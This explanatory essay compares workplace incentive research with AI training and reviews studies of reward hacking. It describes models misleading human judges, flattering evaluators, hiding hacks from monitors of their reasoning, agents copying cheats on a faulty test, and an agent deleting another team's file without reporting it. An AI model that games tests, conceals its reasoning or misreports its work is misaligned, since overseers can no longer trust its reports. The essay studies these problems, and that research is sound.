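*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Its three machine-learning tasks contained optional shortcuts, planted so that an agent could raise its score without a genuine improvement. The agents took these shortcuts in between 21% and 76% of runs. Adding a validity rule to the instructions cut the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62% to 38%, but it changed the other agents' rates by less than ten percentage points, and two of those rates rose. The exact figures may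 be off because two AI models judged what counted as a shortcut, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also among the agents tested.

Some newer models game their scoring far less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests differ from *BAITBENCH*, so we can't measure progress by comparing the two. But the wide gap between models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce gaming, though the scores don't show what the successful developers did.

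### Persuasion and undeserved approval

In the laboratory, referees awarded more undeserved bonuses when workers could talk to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training teaches models to win approval in a similar way. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the basic method of training on people's judgements.)

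They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the models' work on 250 problems for each task, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training. The 35 people who judged the reading task had the text in front of them and three minutes for each answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

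None of these people supplied the reward during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was based on general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on judgements of arguments like these. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because an earlier trial had shown that people relied on a few simple tests.

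| | Rise in approval after training | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports a 1.8-point fall in accuracy for the first row. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

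These results were influential, but the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the text the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning, which wasn't enough to work out the answer to about 87% of the questions. It couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't recognise a right answer, so training could reward little except sounding right.

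Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer base model. They also gave the model room to reason and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't come back. So the missing text alone can't explain the original result.

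The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the model with the task-specific reward model. They found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

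Wen and colleagues' study is better evidence about an extreme case than about ordinary training. In that case, the evaluator can't see whether the work is good and the worker has no means of doing it well. An employee in that position would probably learn to sound convincing too. The 20-point rise in how much bad work people approved shouldn't be taken as the effect of ordinary training.

### Persuasion when the evaluator can see the work

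A more recent experiment doesn't have this flaw. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, using the same model as the evaluator. As evaluator, it received the problem and its full solution, but not the true answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the probability of it answering "Yes".

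At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator tended to accept them.

Even when the evaluator is good enough for a model to learn most of what it needs, the model can end up persuading the evaluator instead of improving its work. This takes longer than it would with a weaker evaluator. Once nearly all its answers are correct, the model can raise its reward much further only by exploiting the evaluator.

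Human evaluators have weaknesses similar to that machine's. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

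### Blocking one channel

When a European bank stopped its loan officers from overruling a formula, the officers changed the figures that went into it. Google reported something comparable in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post released with the model in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

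Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the evaluator couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

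The 61% refers to words rather than hacks, and the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of training. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training runs.

The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts but didn't stop it from taking them. A firm would make the same mistake if it punished employees for admitting that they had padded a report. The commercial bank's loan officers who kept quiet about borrowers in trouble had a similar incentive, because the bad news reflected on them. If the reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, the reasoning is more likely to remain useful evidence of what the model is doing.

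Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to prevent concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. When Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the reasoning to the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but produced reasoning that hid their intention. In the other experiment, the penalty applied only to the model's final actions, but concealment still appeared and carried over to tasks the model hadn't trained on.

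### Hiding or rotating the evaluator

Masking the evaluator's identity worked on the Chinese graduates because they would otherwise have known who was evaluating them. A model in training often doesn't know which evaluator will score its answers, but training still reinforces whatever that evaluator scores highly. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret would therefore achieve little by itself. The developer would have to change which evaluator's score counts from one answer to the next.

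Suppose a developer picks one of three evaluators at random for each answer. The table shows, with invented figures, how much three changes in a model's answers would add to its reward on average:

| | A is always the evaluator | A, B or C at random |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that impresses only A | 3 | 1 |
| A trick that impresses all three | 2 | 2 |
| A real improvement that all three notice | 1.5 | 1.5 |

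Rotating evaluators makes exploiting one evaluator's weakness less rewarding than real work, just as masking made it less worthwhile for employees to court one boss. But if all the evaluators share a weakness, rotation pushes the model towards exploiting it, because that now earns more reward than anything else.

Rentschler and Roberts came close to testing the rotation of evaluators. After their model learned to exploit itself as evaluator, they repeated the training with the average judgement of four models. Picking one of the four at random for each answer would give the same reward on average, so rotation should push training in roughly the same direction. With averaging, the reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved of.

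Rotation would also add noise. Some evaluators are stricter than others, so an answer could score well just because a lenient evaluator graded it. *SetGRPO* (2026) found that random variation in a grader's scores distorts training under GRPO, the method that grades each answer relative to its group. A developer could avoid part of this problem by using the same evaluator for every answer in a group and rotating only between groups.

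Rentschler and Roberts largely eliminated the collapse by showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. This is encouraging for developers who can check only a few answers properly, but school maths has answers that everyone agrees on. For an essay or a research proposal, it's harder to say what the evaluator should see in that 1% of cases.

Hiding the scoring method is more promising for agents that can look up how their work will be scored. A programming agent can often read the tests its code has to pass, and may write code that returns the expected results without solving the problem. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed tests the agents can't see. This is closer to what happened in China, because it removes knowledge the agent would otherwise use. It still won't catch a trick that also works on the hidden tests.

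### Sabotage and imitation

Students who competed for a prize undercounted each other's envelopes, and students under forced ratings kept useful clues to themselves. A model that writes each answer separately can't sabotage competitors or withhold help from them.

Agents that share files or messages have the opportunity to sabotage each other. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion harmed the other team but wasn't sabotage, because the agent was trying to complete its own task and had no rival to beat.

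Vaid's own experiments show that agents can spread bad behaviour even when they aren't competing with each other. About 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to write special code to pass that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

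When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of each member's work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer marked nearly every cheat as rejected, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

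The agents imitated each other rather than sabotaging each other. They weren't competing, and the cheat helped teammates pass the same test, which is almost the reverse of what the students with the clues did. To test for sabotage, researchers would have to reward agents for beating each other and give them a way to spoil each other's work.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in the networks. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when warnings were posted, compared with 30% when they weren't.

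### Quitting, envy and morale

Several of the strongest arguments against forced ranking and unequal pay concern how people react to disappointment. Downgraded employees at the pharmaceutical company quit more often, Indian workers paid less than their co-workers produced less, and some health workers in Sierra Leone made fewer visits after learning how much they might miss out on. These reactions have no obvious counterpart in training. A model can't resign, and it isn't told what rewards other models received. A low reward makes the model less likely to give the same answer again, but it doesn't discourage the model as it might a worker.

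Trained models also have no career concerns, because they are rewarded answer by answer. The Chinese graduates tried to win their evaluators' favor to get a permanent post, and the Indian officials who could never reach the top had less reason to work hard.

### No working day, and far more trials

One argument for weakening incentives is that it saves time and effort that employees would otherwise waste on lobbying. This matters much less for models, because a model can give a correct answer and flatter the user in the same reply by adding a few words. Frankel and Kartik's argument still applies to models, because a score can become less informative as more depends on it.

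Gaming is more dangerous in training because a model makes so many attempts. If a model uses a trick in one answer out of 10,000 and the evaluator always rewards it, the trick will earn at least 100 rewards in a run of a million answers, and probably far more, since each reward makes the trick more common. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this idea to predict which of an AI judge's flaws a model will learn to exploit, by estimating how many answers per training step would earn a reward through each flaw.

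A short test can therefore be misleading. If Rentschler and Roberts had stopped when accuracy first passed 90%, they would have had no reason to doubt their evaluator. Some experiments on employees might also have ended too soon to reveal a problem, but a firm is unlikely to put one person through thousands of appraisals.

Developers can save copies of a model during training and return to an earlier one if the answers get worse, which firms can't do with employees. They can also train identical copies under two different reward rules, whereas a researcher who studies firms has to assume that two groups of employees are similar enough to compare.

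### Rewards that change the worker

Economic models of the workplace usually treat an employee's character as fixed. The pay rule changes what she chooses to do, and a firm that wants honest people can try to hire them. Real jobs change people over time, but training changes a model's dispositions directly, and those changes can affect its behavior on tasks the developer never rewarded.

The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. After the models were trained on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the behavior might spread less between tasks that have little in common.

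Vaid's agents, by contrast, had already finished training. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Without further training, most of the increase in cheating did not carry over to a new conversation.

In one experiment, giving a model a good character first slowed the effect of bad rewards but did not prevent it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this second stage, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original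 model. By the end, the rates were almost the same.

The character training did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model, trained with the same rewards, did so in 34% of its harmful answers. In a separate test, character training also failed to stop the models from learning to cheat on programming tasks, though they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in training. Hiring honest people may protect a firm from a poorly designed bonus for a while, but a developer shouldn't expect character training to give a model much of that protection if training keeps rewarding the opposite behavior.

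### Could models pick up human reactions from text?

Findings about envy and morale may apply in part to trained models, because models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of resentful employees. A model might reproduce these employees' behaviour in a similar situation, whether or not it feels anything.

Vaid makes a related argument about conformity, and expects agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do. Some of the results fit this. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt. They also cheated in 14% of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail, and never when the record was empty. But much of the copying has simpler explanations. An agent can learn how to pass the test from a teammate's cheat, and six honest failures are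 good evidence that honest code won't pass.

Another hint comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, summarised on the web page *Reward Hacking*. Researchers tracked a pattern in the model's internal activity that they associate with desperation. When they asked the model to prove something unprovable, this activity rose through repeated failures and dropped sharply once the model settled on a trivial shortcut. This looks a lot like a frustrated employee cutting corners, but repeated failure could have led to both the activity and the shortcut, so the test doesn't show that one caused the other.

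Researchers could test for envy more directly by telling an agent that another agent had received a larger reward for the same work, then checking whether the first agent's work got worse. A positive result would matter mainly for agents that work in teams and can see each other's results, and much less for ordinary training, where the model is never told what other agents received.
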